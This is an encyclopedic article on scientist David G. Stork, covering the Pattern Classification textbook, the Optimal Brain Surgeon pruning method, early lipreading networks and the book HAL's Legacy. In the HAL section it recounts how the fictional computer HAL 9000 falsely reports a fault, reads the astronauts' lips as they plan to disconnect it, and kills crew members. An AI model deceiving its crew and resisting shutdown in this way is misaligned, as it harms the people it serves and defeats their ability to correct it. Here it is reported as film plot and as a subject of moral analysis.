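# David G. Stork: pattern recognition, computer vision and HAL's Legacy

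## Who is David G. Stork, and what does Pattern Classification teach?

David G. Stork is an American scientist, trained in physics, who spent most of his career in the research laboratories of two technology companies while also teaching at Stanford University. His field is pattern recognition, the task of assigning an input, such as a sound or an image, to a category based on measurements of it. In the history of thought about intelligent machines, he is known mainly for *Pattern Classification*, a standard textbook of the field, and *HAL's Legacy*, a book in which scientists compared the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* with real computing.

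### From physics to Ricoh, Rambus and Stanford

Stork earned his first degree, in physics, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The year was 1976, according to the MIT News article *Scientists, fans mark HAL's birthday*. Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, supervised his thesis. Stork then went to the University of Maryland, College Park, for a master's degree and a doctorate in physics under David Falk. Falk, Dieter Brill and Stork wrote *Seeing the Light*, a textbook on optics in nature, photography and vision.

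Stork then taught at Wellesley, Swarthmore, Clark and Boston University. Including his later posts at Stanford, his departments ranged from physics and mathematics to psychology and art history, according to Stanford University's *David G Stork*. He also studied art history at Wellesley, which is relevant to his later work on paintings. His employers' published biographies do not give dates for his doctorate or these early posts.

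The best evidence for Stork's move to Ricoh, the Japanese maker of copiers and printers, is his patents. Patent Leaderboard's *David G. Stork* lists 80 US patents, 54 of them Ricoh's and 26 Rambus's, though Stanford University puts the total at 64. One of the oldest, on evolution and learning in neural networks, dates from September 1993. Patent applications usually take a year or more to process, so Stork was probably working for Ricoh by 1992. In January 1997 MIT News described him as chief research scientist at the company's research centre in California. When *Pattern Classification* came out at the end of 2000, he was Chief Scientist at Ricoh Innovations, the company's research arm in Menlo Park.

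In August 2011 Stork joined Rambus, a firm in Sunnyvale that licenses chip technology. Rambus (2011) announced that he would lead its work on computational sensing and imaging, in which engineers design a camera's optics together with the software that processes its signal. By 2016 he was a Rambus Fellow, and ACM SIGGRAPH's *David Stork* credits him with founding two corporate groups in computational imaging.

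Descriptions of his position at Stanford differ. The Computer History Museum's *David G. Stork*, from about 2000, describes him as a consulting associate professor of electrical engineering whose main job was at Ricoh. Leonardo's *David G. Stork*, a profile from an organisation for art and science, describes him as an adjunct professor in about 2023. Stanford's own profile lists him as an instructor in Continuing Studies with the appointment "Casual - Other Teaching Staff". The university is the better authority on his formal title, though its profile also lists regular university courses from 2021 to 2025, including digital image processing, the Fourier transform and the image processing of fine art.

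Several learned societies elected Stork a fellow. The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) had done so by 2011. Rambus (2012) announced his later election by the optics society SPIE, and the Optical Society of America elected him in 2016. He was still a senior member of the engineers' society IEEE in 2016 and became a fellow there later. Diatrope's *Biographical sketches*, a page on Stork's own website, gives the IEEE citation as "contributions to pattern recognition and image analysis".

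### A book from 1973 and its second edition

Richard Duda and Peter Hart wrote the original book, *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*, while they worked at SRI, a research institute in California. Hart had already helped to invent A*, a method of finding shortest paths that route planners still use. Wiley published the book in 1973, and Thomas Cover (1973), in *Book Reviews*, compared it with four rival texts that had appeared at about the same time. Duda had written most of the first half, on statistical methods, and Hart most of the second, on the analysis of pictures, a subject that none of the rivals covered. Cover called the book "extremely scholarly and solid" and thought both its chapter on linear methods and its discussion of the trouble that too many features cause excellent. He had complaints too: it left out work on how estimated probabilities perform in classification,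 and it stated many of its geometrical results without proof. (Cover was not a distant judge. He and Hart had published a well-known theorem together in 1967.)

The subject seems to have grown more than anyone involved expected. In *Letters to the Editor*, a page of the January 2005 IAPR newsletter, Duda recalled asking Cover how one could justify a university course on a topic of such narrow interest. Cover answered that it made a perfectly good excuse for teaching linear algebra and probability.

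Stork joined Duda and Hart for the second edition, very likely through Hart's position at Ricoh. Hart founded Ricoh Innovations in 1997, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Peter Hart*, and was its president when the new edition appeared. The two had already worked together, as Patent Leaderboard lists a November 1997 Ricoh patent on secure fax transmission naming both men. In the preface to the second edition of *Pattern Classification*, Duda, Hart and Stork (2001) thanked Ricoh Innovations first, for supporting Stork and Hart through a long project that would not yield a product. Duda wrote in a letter that the edition would never have appeared without Hart's encouragement and Stork's "energy, creativity and enthusiasm". Stork seems to have done much of the work. His name comes first under the preface, and Sargur Srihari, a specialist in document recognition, credited him with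 the updating in an endorsement reprinted on a bookseller's page, Krainaksiazek.pl's *Pattern Classification*.

The new edition dropped scene analysis. Duda and colleagues explained that in 1973 one book could cover both the theory of classification and its one important application without being superficial, but by 2000 it could not, so they kept the theory. Stork later took up the analysis of pictures himself, in his work on paintings. They replaced scene analysis with chapters on neural networks, stochastic methods such as simulated annealing, decision trees and grammars, and results in learning theory that hold for any algorithm. They also added hidden Markov models, then the main tool of speech recognition, along with worked examples, computer exercises and a solutions manual. Students at Stanford and San Jose State University had tried the manuscript in class.

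The book's age shows in how little space it gives to convolutional networks, the design behind the leap in image recognition in the 2010s. They take up about two of its more than 600 pages, although Yann LeCun, who had developed them, reviewed the chapter that covers them.

When IAPR (2004) printed readers' comments on textbooks in its newsletter, *Pattern Classification* drew by far the most. They were mostly favourable, with a single complaint, which Duda thought mild beside some of the reviews on Amazon. Wiley's page for the book quotes eight reviews, all warm or at least polite, but publishers choose which reviews to quote. The strongest claims about the book's reach come from Stork's own website, which describes it as the best-selling textbook in the field of all time, translated into three languages and used in courses at more than 290 universities. The IAPR comments are consistent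 with wide use but cannot confirm those figures.

### How to sort fish

Duda and colleagues introduce the subject with an imaginary fish-packing plant that wants to separate salmon from sea bass on a conveyor belt. A camera photographs each fish. Software evens out the lighting, then isolates the fish from the background and from other fish, a step called segmentation. It then measures a few properties of the fish, called *features*. The rule or program that assigns a category from these features is a *classifier*.

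Someone at the plant remarks that sea bass are usually longer than salmon, so the engineers try length. They measure some sample fish, but the two species overlap too much for any cut-off to work well. Brightness of the scales works better, since sea bass are lighter, though some overlap remains. The engineers then add width, so each fish becomes a point on a plane, with brightness on one axis and width on the other. The classifier is now a line across that plane, called the decision boundary, with salmon on one side and bass on the other.

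Where should the boundary go? The *Bayes decision rule* is to choose the category with the highest probability given the features, computed from how common each category is and how well it explains them. Suppose that two thirds of the catch is salmon and one third sea bass, and that the camera registers a brightness that 20 per cent of salmon have and 60 per cent of bass. Out of 300 fish, 200 are salmon, and 40 of those are this bright. The other 100 are bass, and 60 of those are this bright. So of the 100 fish with this brightness, 60 are bass. In symbols, with *x* for the observed brightness:

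P(bass | x) = P(x | bass) × P(bass) / [P(x | bass) × P(bass) + P(x | salmon) × P(salmon)]

= (0.6 × 1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3) = 0.6

The rule classifies the fish as a bass, although salmon are twice as common. Each species' share of the catch is its *prior* probability, 0.2 and 0.6 are *likelihoods*, and the result is the *posterior* probability. A quicker way to get the same answer is to compare ratios. The brightness is three times as likely for a bass, which outweighs salmon being twice as common.

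Four in ten of these fish are salmon, and the rule mislabels all of them. No other rule that uses brightness alone would make fewer mistakes on average, so the Bayes rule is the standard for judging all other classifiers. For example, the 1973 book includes a result about a very simple method that gives each new fish the label of the most similar fish on record. Once the records are large enough, this method makes at most twice as many errors as the Bayes rule.

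Making the fewest errors may not be best for the plant, though. In the book's story, customers who buy sea bass do not mind an occasional piece of salmon in the can, while customers who buy salmon object loudly to bass. If bass in a salmon can costs the plant three times as much as salmon in a bass can, the cheapest policy is to call a fish bass whenever the probability of bass is above one quarter, even if the fish is more likely a salmon.

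The calculation assumes that we know the priors and likelihoods and that they don't change. If bass fall to a fifth of the catch next season, the probability of bass at the same brightness drops from 0.6 to about 0.43, and salmon becomes the better choice. A program using last season's numbers would still classify the fish as bass. The calculation also assumes that the list of categories is complete (a trout would be classified as bass or salmon) and that the software has isolated one whole fish in the image.

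In practice engineers have to estimate the likelihoods from samples, and much of the book explains how. They can assume that brightness in each species follows a bell curve and fit its mean and spread, or they can assume no particular shape and estimate the likelihood at a given brightness from the samples near it. Either approach can work well with one feature, but with many features there are too few samples. If the engineers divide each feature into ten bands, one feature gives ten cells and five give 100,000, nearly all of them empty after a few thousand fish. Cover admired the first edition's account of G. F. Hughes's result on this problem. With a fixed number of samples, dividing the features more finely lowers the average error at first but eventually raises it, and in the limit the classifier does no better than a coin toss.

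A boundary can go wrong in a similar way. An engineer can always draw a line wiggly enough to put every sample fish on its proper side, but that line follows the quirks of those particular fish and will probably do badly on new ones. This is called overfitting, and success on new cases is called generalisation. A smoother boundary that misplaces a few of the samples often generalises better. It is hard to decide how much smoother it should be, and the book has no universal answer. In the chapter on learning theory, Duda and colleagues present the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no classifier beats any other on average over all possible problems, so a method's success depends on how well its assumptions suit the problem at hand.

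A *neural network* is a classifier built of simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. A single unit can compute the Bayes rule for yes-or-no features that are independent of one another within each species. Each feature then contributes its own likelihood ratio, the ratios multiply, and their logarithms add, so the rule reduces to a weighted sum and a threshold. Layers of units can also produce curved boundaries. The standard training method, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. With enough units and examples, the outputs approach the posterior probabilities without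 anyone having to supply the likelihoods.

A network with too many weights also overfits. The book's remedies include stopping training early, shrinking the weights during training, and pruning, which means removing weights the network can do without. Stork had worked on pruning at Ricoh.

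## How did Stork prune neural networks and build machines that read lips?

Stork worked on both pruning and lipreading at Ricoh's research centre in Menlo Park in the early 1990s. The pruning method can be reduced to two short formulas. He built the lipreading machines over several years with four main collaborators: Gregory Wolff, Earl Levine, K. Venkatesh Prasad and Marcus Hennecke.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

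To prune a trained network, Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, estimates how much the network's error would rise if one weight were set to zero and all the others were adjusted to compensate as well as possible. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, they argued that the obvious approach, removing the smallest weights because they supposedly matter least, often removes the wrong ones, since a small weight can be essential and a large one can have a function that another weight could take over.

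The estimate assumes that training has brought the error to a minimum. The slope there is zero, so for small changes in the weights what counts is the curvature, meaning how sharply the error bends upwards as the weights move. A matrix H, the Hessian, holds this information as second derivatives of the error, one for every pair of weights. The cost of deleting weight *q* is

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

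where [H⁻¹]_qq is the *q*th number on the diagonal of the inverse of H. The weights then change by

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column *q* of H⁻¹)

which sets weight *q* to zero and adjusts the rest.

For a network with two weights, w = (1, 1.2), and H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], the inverse of H is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Deleting the first weight raises the error by 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.5, and deleting the second raises it by 1.2²/(2 × 2) = 0.36. The method therefore deletes the second weight, although it is larger, and increases the first from 1 to 1.6. Without that adjustment, deleting the second weight would raise the error by 0.72. Deleting the smaller weight without adjusting the other would raise it by 1.

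The adjustment is possible because the 1s off the diagonal of H mean that a change in one weight can partly offset a change in the other. An earlier method by Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla, Optimal Brain Damage, ignored these entries to save computation. Hassibi and Stork found, to their surprise, that the entries were large in every problem they tried. One problem used a nine-weight network for "exclusive or", which has to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a suitable weight every time, but the two older methods sometimes deleted one that the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage.

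They also tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on the MONK's problems, three small benchmark puzzles for learning programs. The best earlier networks had been trained with a method that shrinks weights, but Optimal Brain Surgeon still reduced the number of weights from 58 to 14, 39 to 15, and 39 to 4, with no loss of accuracy. The pruned networks were small enough for someone to recover the logical rules behind the data.

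Hassibi and Stork pruned their own version of NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, a cut of 72 per cent. The paper's abstract compares the final size with the 18,000 weights of the original NETtalk, but the fair comparison is with the network they started from. The pruning needed a round of retraining along the way. The error on test data fell from 5,259 to 4,701 on the paper's scale, so the pruned network generalised better.

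The main drawback is the computing and storage that H⁻¹ requires. H has a row and a column for every weight, so 5,546 weights mean about 31 million entries, and doubling the weights quadruples the entries. Hassibi and Stork found a way to build the inverse directly in one pass through the training examples, but the work still grows with the square of the number of weights. In a follow-up paper, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues explored a version that needs less computing and storage. Even so, for a language model with seven billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, more than any computer could store.

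Two methods for compressing language models, GPTQ and SparseGPT, avoid this problem by working on one layer at a time. Elias Frantar, Dan Alistarh and colleagues published them in 2022 and 2023. Both try to keep each layer's output close to the original, without tracking the whole model's error. The matrix then depends only on the layer's inputs and typically has a few thousand rows. SparseGPT deletes weights and adjusts others to compensate, much as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. GPTQ rounds weights to fewer digits and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded.

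### What the face adds to the sound

Speech recognisers of the early 1990s made many mistakes, especially with certain pairs of sounds. "Mi" and "ni" are hard to tell apart by ear, but the lips close for "m" and not for "n". "Bi" and "pi" look alike, but a listener can separate them by the delay between the burst of air and the start of the voice. *Lipreading by neural networks*, by Wolff, Prasad and colleagues, argued from this pattern that a camera would help most where sound was least reliable. A camera is even more useful in noise, which especially damages the sounds shaped by the visible parts of the mouth, as Sejnowski, Yuhas and colleagues had noted. "B" and "k" look quite different but are among the first pairs that people confuse in noise.

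*Neural network acoustic and visual speech recognition system*, a patent by Stork, Wolff and Levine, describes the group's first machine. A commercial motion tracker followed ten reflective markers stuck on the talker's nose, chin and lips, so the machine did not have to find the mouth in a picture. From the markers, software computed five distances: nose to chin, the opening of the mouth, the width between its corners, and a height and a width measured partway along the lips. The software rotated each frame to make the line from nose to chin vertical and subtracted each talker's values at rest, so that a tilted head or a large face made little difference.

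People would not want to wear reflective markers to talk to a computer, so the next machine used ordinary grayscale video. Its software used image edges to find the eyes and mouth, cropped a 64-by-64-pixel square around the mouth, and measured brightness along one vertical and one horizontal line. Lips, teeth, tongue and the dark gap between the lips appear as peaks and valleys in brightness along those lines. The 17 features for each frame were the height and width of the mouth and the positions of the peaks and valleys, their brightness and its rate of change.

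That is a large reduction from 4,096 pixels. *Visual Speech Recognition with Stochastic Networks*, a paper on recognising spoken digits, called such features "hand-crafted" and described the reduction as their advantage. But the classifier receives only what the designers thought to measure. Wolff and colleagues wanted to add lip rounding and the way the lower lip tucks under the teeth for "f".

### Finding a syllable in time

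A talker may begin a syllable a little early or late, so the classifier cannot rely on the mouth being open at a particular frame. The Ricoh group used a *time-delay neural network*, a design that Alexander Waibel had developed for sound. In the video version by Wolff and colleagues, the input is the 17 features over 24 frames, or about 0.8 seconds. A unit in the first layer receives five consecutive frames. Copies of that unit with the same weights cover frames 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and so on, so a pattern such as lips parting produces the same response whenever it happens. The layer has three such sets.

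The second layer has one row of units for each possible syllable, and every unit in it receives 11 consecutive positions from the first layer. Its output measures how likely the syllable is in that stretch of time. The last layer adds up each row and divides by the total of all the rows to give one probability per syllable. Because copies of a unit at different times share the same weights, the whole video network has only 428 separate weights for backpropagation to set. Convolutional networks share weights across a picture in the same way. The sound network has the same design, but its input is the energy in 14 frequency bands over one second.

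### Combining sound and image

Each network returns a probability for every syllable. Suppose that all syllables are equally common and that, for any given syllable, errors in the sound are unrelated to errors in the image. Bayes' rule, the formula behind the fish calculation, then gives the combined probability of each syllable as the product of its two probabilities, divided by the sum of the products for all the syllables:

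P(c | sound, image) = P(c | sound) × P(c | image) / Σₖ P(k | sound) × P(k | image)

Suppose the choice is between "m" and "n". The sound gives "n" a probability of 0.55 and "m" 0.45, while the image shows closed lips and gives "m" 0.9 and "n" 0.1. The products are 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 for "m" and 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 for "n". Dividing 0.405 by their sum, 0.46, gives "m" a combined probability of about 0.88. The sound alone slightly favors "n", which is wrong, but the image favors "m" strongly enough to correct the error.

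Wolff and colleagues liked this rule partly because it adds no new weights and does not need the sound and image to line up exactly in time. It also adjusts to a bad signal. If the camera fails and the image network rates every syllable equally likely, its numbers cancel and the result depends on the sound alone. But this only works when a network with a bad signal gives uncertain answers. An image network that gave 0.9 to the wrong syllable would bias the result toward that syllable.

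People seem to combine the two senses in a similar way. Wolff and colleagues cite experiments by Dominic Massaro and others in which multiplying people's response rates for sound alone and sight alone accurately predicted their responses to both together. The assumption of independence also seemed to hold for the group's own recordings, though these were few. The patent describes two other designs that merge sound and image earlier, inside the network. Stork and colleagues expected these to perform better in general because they can learn which sights go with which sounds.

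### What the experiments found

The first machine chose among ten spoken letters. Wolff, Levine and Stork (1992), in *Neural network lipreading system for improved speech recognition*, reported that in loud pink noise, a hiss weighted towards low frequencies, it was correct 43 per cent of the time with sound alone and 75 per cent (74 in the patent) with sound and image. Adding the camera removed more than half of the errors, and nobody had to instruct the system to give the image more weight. The machine also responded to conflicting inputs much as people do in the McGurk effect, where someone who hears "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga" often reports "da".

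Stork and colleagues simulated the noise in this test by adding random numbers to the sound analyser's output, so the talkers never heard it. People in a noisy room speak louder and move their lips more, and the test could not show whether these changes help or hinder a lipreading machine.

The video machine had an easier vocabulary of five syllables, "ba", "da", "fa", "la" and "ma". Ten talkers repeated each one five times, without added noise. Four repetitions were used for training and one for testing. Guessing would get 20 per cent right. The image network got 54 per cent, the sound network 64 and the two together 72. Earlier work by the group, with only four talkers, had reached 95 per cent.

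One repetition of five syllables by ten talkers makes 50 test recordings, so the scores correspond to 27, 32 and 36 correct answers. Adding the camera raised the number correct from 32 to 36. Even if it corrected four mistakes and introduced none, the gain could well be due to chance. Wolff and colleagues wrote that the combined system cut the error rate by 25 per cent, but going from 36 per cent wrong to 28 is a cut of 22 per cent. They also called the task "speaker-independent". One network did serve all ten talkers, but the test recordings came from the same ten people as the training recordings, so the test did not measure how well the network would do with anyone else.

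Neither test could show much about ordinary speech, either. The machines chose from a short list and would have matched any other sound to an item on it. They did not have to find where one word ends and the next begins, and they could not use the rest of a sentence to identify an unclear word. The noise result is the stronger evidence that lip reading helps, because the gain was so large.

By 1995 the field was large enough for a two-week NATO workshop in south-west France, with 45 participants from 12 countries. The NATO Advanced Study Institute's *Call for Papers and Participation* said the central aim was to use visual information to improve speech recognisers, especially in noise. Stork and Hennecke edited the resulting 44-chapter volume, *Speechreading by humans and machines* (1996), which its publisher called the first comprehensive book on the subject. It deals with people first and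 machines second, and its topics range from brain scans and illusions to computer vision. One of the editors' main conclusions from the workshop was that human speechreading varies greatly with the talker, the noise, the viewer's hearing and whether the viewer knows the topic. They also called the field "both fascinating and potentially lucrative".

### Lipreading in 2026

Machines now lipread whole sentences with an open vocabulary. They are usually tested on LRS3, a set of clips from TED and TEDx talks, and scored by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists error rates on LRS3 that fall from 58.9 per cent in 2018 to 12.8 per cent in 2024, the latter from a system trained on 100,000 hours of video. In October 2026, Zhang, Wan and colleagues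 reached 13.2 per cent with about 5,000 hours in *Learning Visual Speech Representations via Cross-Modal Distillation and Joint Face-Lip Modeling*. By comparison, the Ricoh group trained on about three minutes of syllables.

Much of the progress on less data comes from using sound and language during training. Zhang and colleagues trained their video network to predict the internal signals of Whisper, a speech recogniser, as it processed the matching sound, and then attached a language model to turn the result into text. Among systems whose only transcribed training data is the 433 hours in LRS3, the best 2025 result listed by Yeo and colleagues is an error rate of 22.0 per cent, from a system that also used each video's title and description. Yeo and colleagues' own system reached 19.4 per cent. It first fills in the words it predicts with most confidence, then uses them to settle the doubtful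 ones. This helps because the 40 or so sounds of English produce only 10 to 13 distinguishable lip shapes.

Speech recognition from audio has improved even more, which weakens the original reason for adding a camera. *Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) reports error rates on LRS3 of 17.6 per cent from video alone, 0.9 per cent from audio alone and 0.8 per cent from both, so in clean recordings there are almost no errors left for video to correct.

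Lip-reading systems do worse on material other than TED talks, as Jain and Harte (2026) found when they tested three published systems in *AVSRBench*. By sight alone, word error rates were 67 to 116 per cent on six-word commands such as "place green at B 4 now", and 93 to 311 per cent on Zoom conversations. Adding the image to the sound often increased errors. On the commands, it raised the best system's error rate from 12.6 per cent to 21.5, and Jain and Harte blame fusion methods that rely on the image however poor it is. But when speakers heard loud noise through headphones, and so exaggerated their lip movements, adding the image cut that system's error rate from 14.0 per cent to 11.7. This supports the Ricoh group's expectation about noise, though the benefit came from the exaggerated lip movements, which their simulation left out.

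Machines can already read single words from silent video better than people can. In *The Lipreading Gap*, Jain and Harte (2026) found that the best system they tested had a word error rate of 65 per cent on 2,189 words, compared with 83 per cent for human viewers. Its errors depended more on how rare a word was in its training data than on how hard the word was to see. A program given no video, only the first three sounds of each word, got 41 per cent of the words right, compared with 17 per cent for the human viewers. The program had an advantage, since working out those three sounds is most of a lipreader's job, but the result suggests that knowledge of English can greatly help a system that sees only part of a word.

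The camera angle also matters, and HAL reads the astronauts' lips from the side in *2001*. In the *AVSRBench* tests, a turn of 30 degrees made little difference, but in full profile the best system's error rate from video alone rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent.

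## How did Stork come to edit HAL's Legacy, and what did Stork say there?

Stork's interest in lipreading machines goes back to a scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film by the director Stanley Kubrick and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. HAL 9000, the talking computer that runs the spaceship Discovery, reports a fault in a part that turns out to work. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole shut themselves in a soundproof pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, and HAL reads their lips through the window. It then kills Poole and three hibernating crewmen before Bowman shuts it down.

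### From the pod scene to the book

Stork wrote that he was "a young boy" when he saw the film in Cinerama, a very wide-screen format, in an article partly reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Happy (belated) 25th Birthday, HAL!* (2017). He said that this and dozens of later viewings helped lead him to pattern recognition. His California licence plate read "HAL 9000", which he conceded was perhaps a bit much.

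Clarke had not wanted the pod scene in the film. Garfinkel (1997), in *Happy Birthday, HAL*, quotes Stork as saying that Clarke thought a talker's image held too little information for lipreading. Kubrick insisted on the scene for dramatic effect. As an informal test, Stork asked a professional lipreader to read the astronauts' lips, and she could not.

While Stork was at Ricoh and compiling the book, he mentioned the lipreader to a newspaper reporter from the area around Urbana, Illinois, HAL's fictional birthplace. Wurth's *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality* gives a much longer working title, which described the book as "Leading Scientists" on HAL and on the prospects for intelligent machines. Two contributors were local: Ravishankar Iyer, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and Stephen Wolfram, whose software company was in neighbouring Champaign. Stork doesn't mention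 in any of his later accounts who first proposed the book.

Sources disagree about when the book was published. Stork (1997), in *HAL's Legacy*, the notice for a talk at Stanford, put the release in October 1996. Kirkus Reviews (1996) gave 1 January 1997, and The Irish Times' *Happy birthday, HAL* reported publication in the week of 12 January 1997, the day HAL becomes operational in Clarke's novel. MIT Press probably had copies ready in the autumn and timed the official publication, with its 1997 imprint, for HAL's birthday. In a tribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who died in 2016, Stork remembered working on the book "around 1999". That cannot be right, since the book was already out, and he may have been thinking of the television documentary that followed it.

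### Sixteen chapters, a website and a film

Clarke wrote the foreword. Stork wrote the opening chapter and the one on speechreading, and he interviewed Wolfram and Minsky. Minsky had advised Kubrick on the set. Most of the other chapters compare one of HAL's features or abilities, such as its hardware, speech, common sense or emotions, with the real technology of 1996.

In the chess chapter, Murray Campbell, one of the builders of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, traced HAL's game against Poole to a 1913 Hamburg game between two undistinguished players. HAL makes a move that is not the best available but sets a trap for a player of Poole's strength. Chess programs of the 1990s did not normally do this, because they assumed that the opponent would always find the best reply. Campbell concluded that HAL plays like a human and understands how humans think. He also pointed out that the supposedly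 infallible HAL announces a move wrongly well before the trouble starts, saying "Queen to Bishop three" instead of "Queen to Bishop six".

Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind is Going* (1996) reported that by December 1996 MIT Press had launched a web edition that alternated complete chapters with abstracts. The Irish Times reported that eight chapters appeared in full. On HAL's birthday, Stork, Minsky, Campbell and Rosalind Picard, who wrote the chapter on emotions, spoke to an overflowing hall at MIT. HAL was born in 1997 in the novel but in 1992 in the film. Stork argued for the novel's date, asking who would want a nine-year-old computer on a space mission. According to MIT News, he added, "Maybe NASA, I'm afraid."

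Most reviewers liked the book. Hubbard (1997), in *Review of HAL's Legacy*, valued it because the contributors were working researchers with a common frame of reference, and Kirkus Reviews called it "not bad as film criticism either". The Irish Times review was also warm but said the book played down the film's politics. The harshest review, Pham's *Dave, Stop, I'm Afraid* in a Silicon Valley weekly, praised Picard's chapter and the Wolfram interview but complained that much of the rest droned on like a first-year computing text, that some contributors had little to say about the film, and that Stork should have edited more firmly. Yee (1997), in *HAL's Legacy*, by contrast, called the links to the film substantial.

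Campbell's chapter supports Yee. Raymond Kurzweil's chapter on speech recognition gives some support to Pham, since many of its pages cover the field's history from Alexander Graham Bell onwards. Kurzweil did play some of Bowman's lines to his company's dictation program, which recognised them. But he had trained the program on two of the phrases beforehand, and it could only handle words or short phrases separated by pauses. His remark that "we've already created HAL" in this respect was therefore generous, even with the exceptions he allowed.

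Stork wrote and presented the documentary *2001: HAL's Legacy*, which covered the same questions as the book. Tarbox (2000), in *2001*, described a crew filming at Brown University in October 2000. The crew interviewed Andy van Dam about computer graphics, which had advanced enormously since Kubrick's film, and Eugene Charniak about language, which had proved much harder than people expected in the 1960s. According to the Computer History Museum's *2001* (2001), the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the project. Stork showed a 90-minute version at Stanford on 20 November 2001, and the American public network PBS broadcast a shorter one a week later.

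### "The Best-Informed Dream"

Stork (1997) took the title of his opening chapter, *The best-informed dream*, from a film reviewer's description of *2001*. The chapter, which *HAL Origins* reproduces along with parts of several others, begins with the film. Stork thought that knowing more science makes most science fiction films look worse and *2001* look better. He was also interested in its mistakes, such as the many buttons in Discovery's pods. He thought they were there because Kubrick and Clarke hadn't realized that one screen with the right software can replace any number of special-purpose controls. Wolfram makes the same point in his interview.

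Stork said bluntly that nobody would build a machine with HAL's intelligence by 2001. But he reported a general consensus among the contributors that nothing in principle prevented building one, "not quantum gravity, not some secret mystical élan vital".

They disagreed about nearly everything else. Minsky thought that researchers had abandoned general principles of learning and reasoning too early, in favour of practical problems such as chess. Kurzweil proposed scanning a human brain and copying it into a computer. Douglas Lenat, who ran the Cyc project, wanted to enter a huge number of common-sense facts by hand, so that a computer might then learn more by reading. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a machine would have to explore the world and learn from what happened. Stork wrote that his own "background and sentiments" were close to Dennett's and Lenat's, although he might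 stress the role of learning somewhat differently. He doubted that Kurzweil's copied brain would reveal much about how brains learn or represent information.

Stork argued that computers had overtaken HAL in some respects and not in others because they had succeeded where people could define a task narrowly and specify it easily. Chess is such a task, with a few fixed rules and a clear way to win. Conversation is harder to specify because it can turn to anything, and in speech recognition even choosing between "their" and "there" requires some understanding of what the speaker means. He added that the best chess and speechreading programs worked quite unlike people and, though useful, did not lead towards true AI.

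His list of successes is less convincing than the explanation. It included speech and planning, although elsewhere in the chapter he called convincing artificial speech an unsolved problem and said that computers of the time were no good at planning. Stork (2001) revised the list in *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001*, which put only chess, hardware and graphics ahead of the film and moved speech and planning to the failures, alongside language, vision, lipreading and common sense.

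### How the forecasts turned out

Stork thought it almost certain that the world's best chess player would soon be a computer, "perhaps even by the year 2001". He had been a little more cautious with Wurth, predicting that two or three humans would still be able to win in 2001. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, four months after the book's official publication. One match did not settle who was best, and top players still drew matches against other programs in 2002 and 2003. By the end of that decade computers were clearly stronger, so Stork's forecast was right to within a few years.

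Stork's prediction about scene analysis was less accurate. He imagined a computer that could describe any scene in words, whether a seaside village at sunset or a crowded railway station, and suspected that this would be "one of the last cognitive tasks" that computers would do well. By 2025 it was a standard feature of consumer chatbots, which could describe a photograph of either scene and answer questions about it. Simple scene description also came before general conversation. In 2017, when no computer could yet hold a general conversation, Stork himself mentioned networks that gave simple descriptions of scenes. He was right, though, that the task depended on combining vision with language, and today the same models usually handle both.

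Wolfram came closer in his interview with Stork (1996). Stork asked whether simple systems could deal with problems as hard as scene analysis, which he called his favourite. Wolfram guessed that general-purpose mechanisms would be enough, without elaborate special-purpose machinery. He was right that the mechanism would be general, but he expected something like cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules, and it turned out to be large neural networks trained on examples.

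Stork's forecast about meaning is harder to judge. He wrote that problems of semantics, common sense and world knowledge would always limit speech recognition and would occupy science "for many decades to come". Speech recognisers now make almost no errors on clean recordings, and nobody had to enter common sense into them by hand. Transcription is easier than understanding, but by 2025 chatbots could also follow long conversations, translate, and answer most everyday questions about how the world works. Machines took less than three decades to reach that point, so Stork was too pessimistic if he meant that they would need many decades to handle ordinary language. He may still be right if he meant that scientists would need that long to explain how a mind or a machine represents meaning. Developers train language models without specifying how they should store what they learn, and researchers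 can explain only part of how the models work.

These models also learned mostly from text and did not need Lenat's hand-entered facts or the robot childhood Dennett had in mind. Stork's reservation about the role of learning therefore looks sensible, though he did not say in the chapter what he would have done differently.

Garfinkel also quotes Stork as saying that the hardware for a HAL was already available and that only software, organisation and learning were missing. Kurzweil disagreed in HAL's Legacy, writing that even in 2001 computers would have neither the speed nor the memory. Kurzweil was nearer the truth. Better designs for neural networks mattered a great deal, but training today's models also takes far more computing power than any machine of 1997 could supply.

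### Who is to blame when HAL kills?

Towards the end of his chapter, Stork asked whether HAL murders Poole and the three hibernating men, whom or what we should punish if so, and whether it is immoral to disconnect HAL "without a trial!" He thought these questions had more force because HAL shows more feeling than the astronauts do, and so wins the audience's sympathy. He summarised Dennett's view but did not answer the questions himself. He described his views as close to Dennett's on how to build an intelligent machine, but did not say whether he agreed with him about whom to blame for what it does.

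*Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020) is a reprint of the book's closing chapter, "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?". It starts from the legal requirement that a murderer have *mens rea* ("guilty mind"), a culpable state of mind such as a purpose or a belief. The law does not require remorse or any other emotion, so a machine without emotions could in principle meet this requirement.

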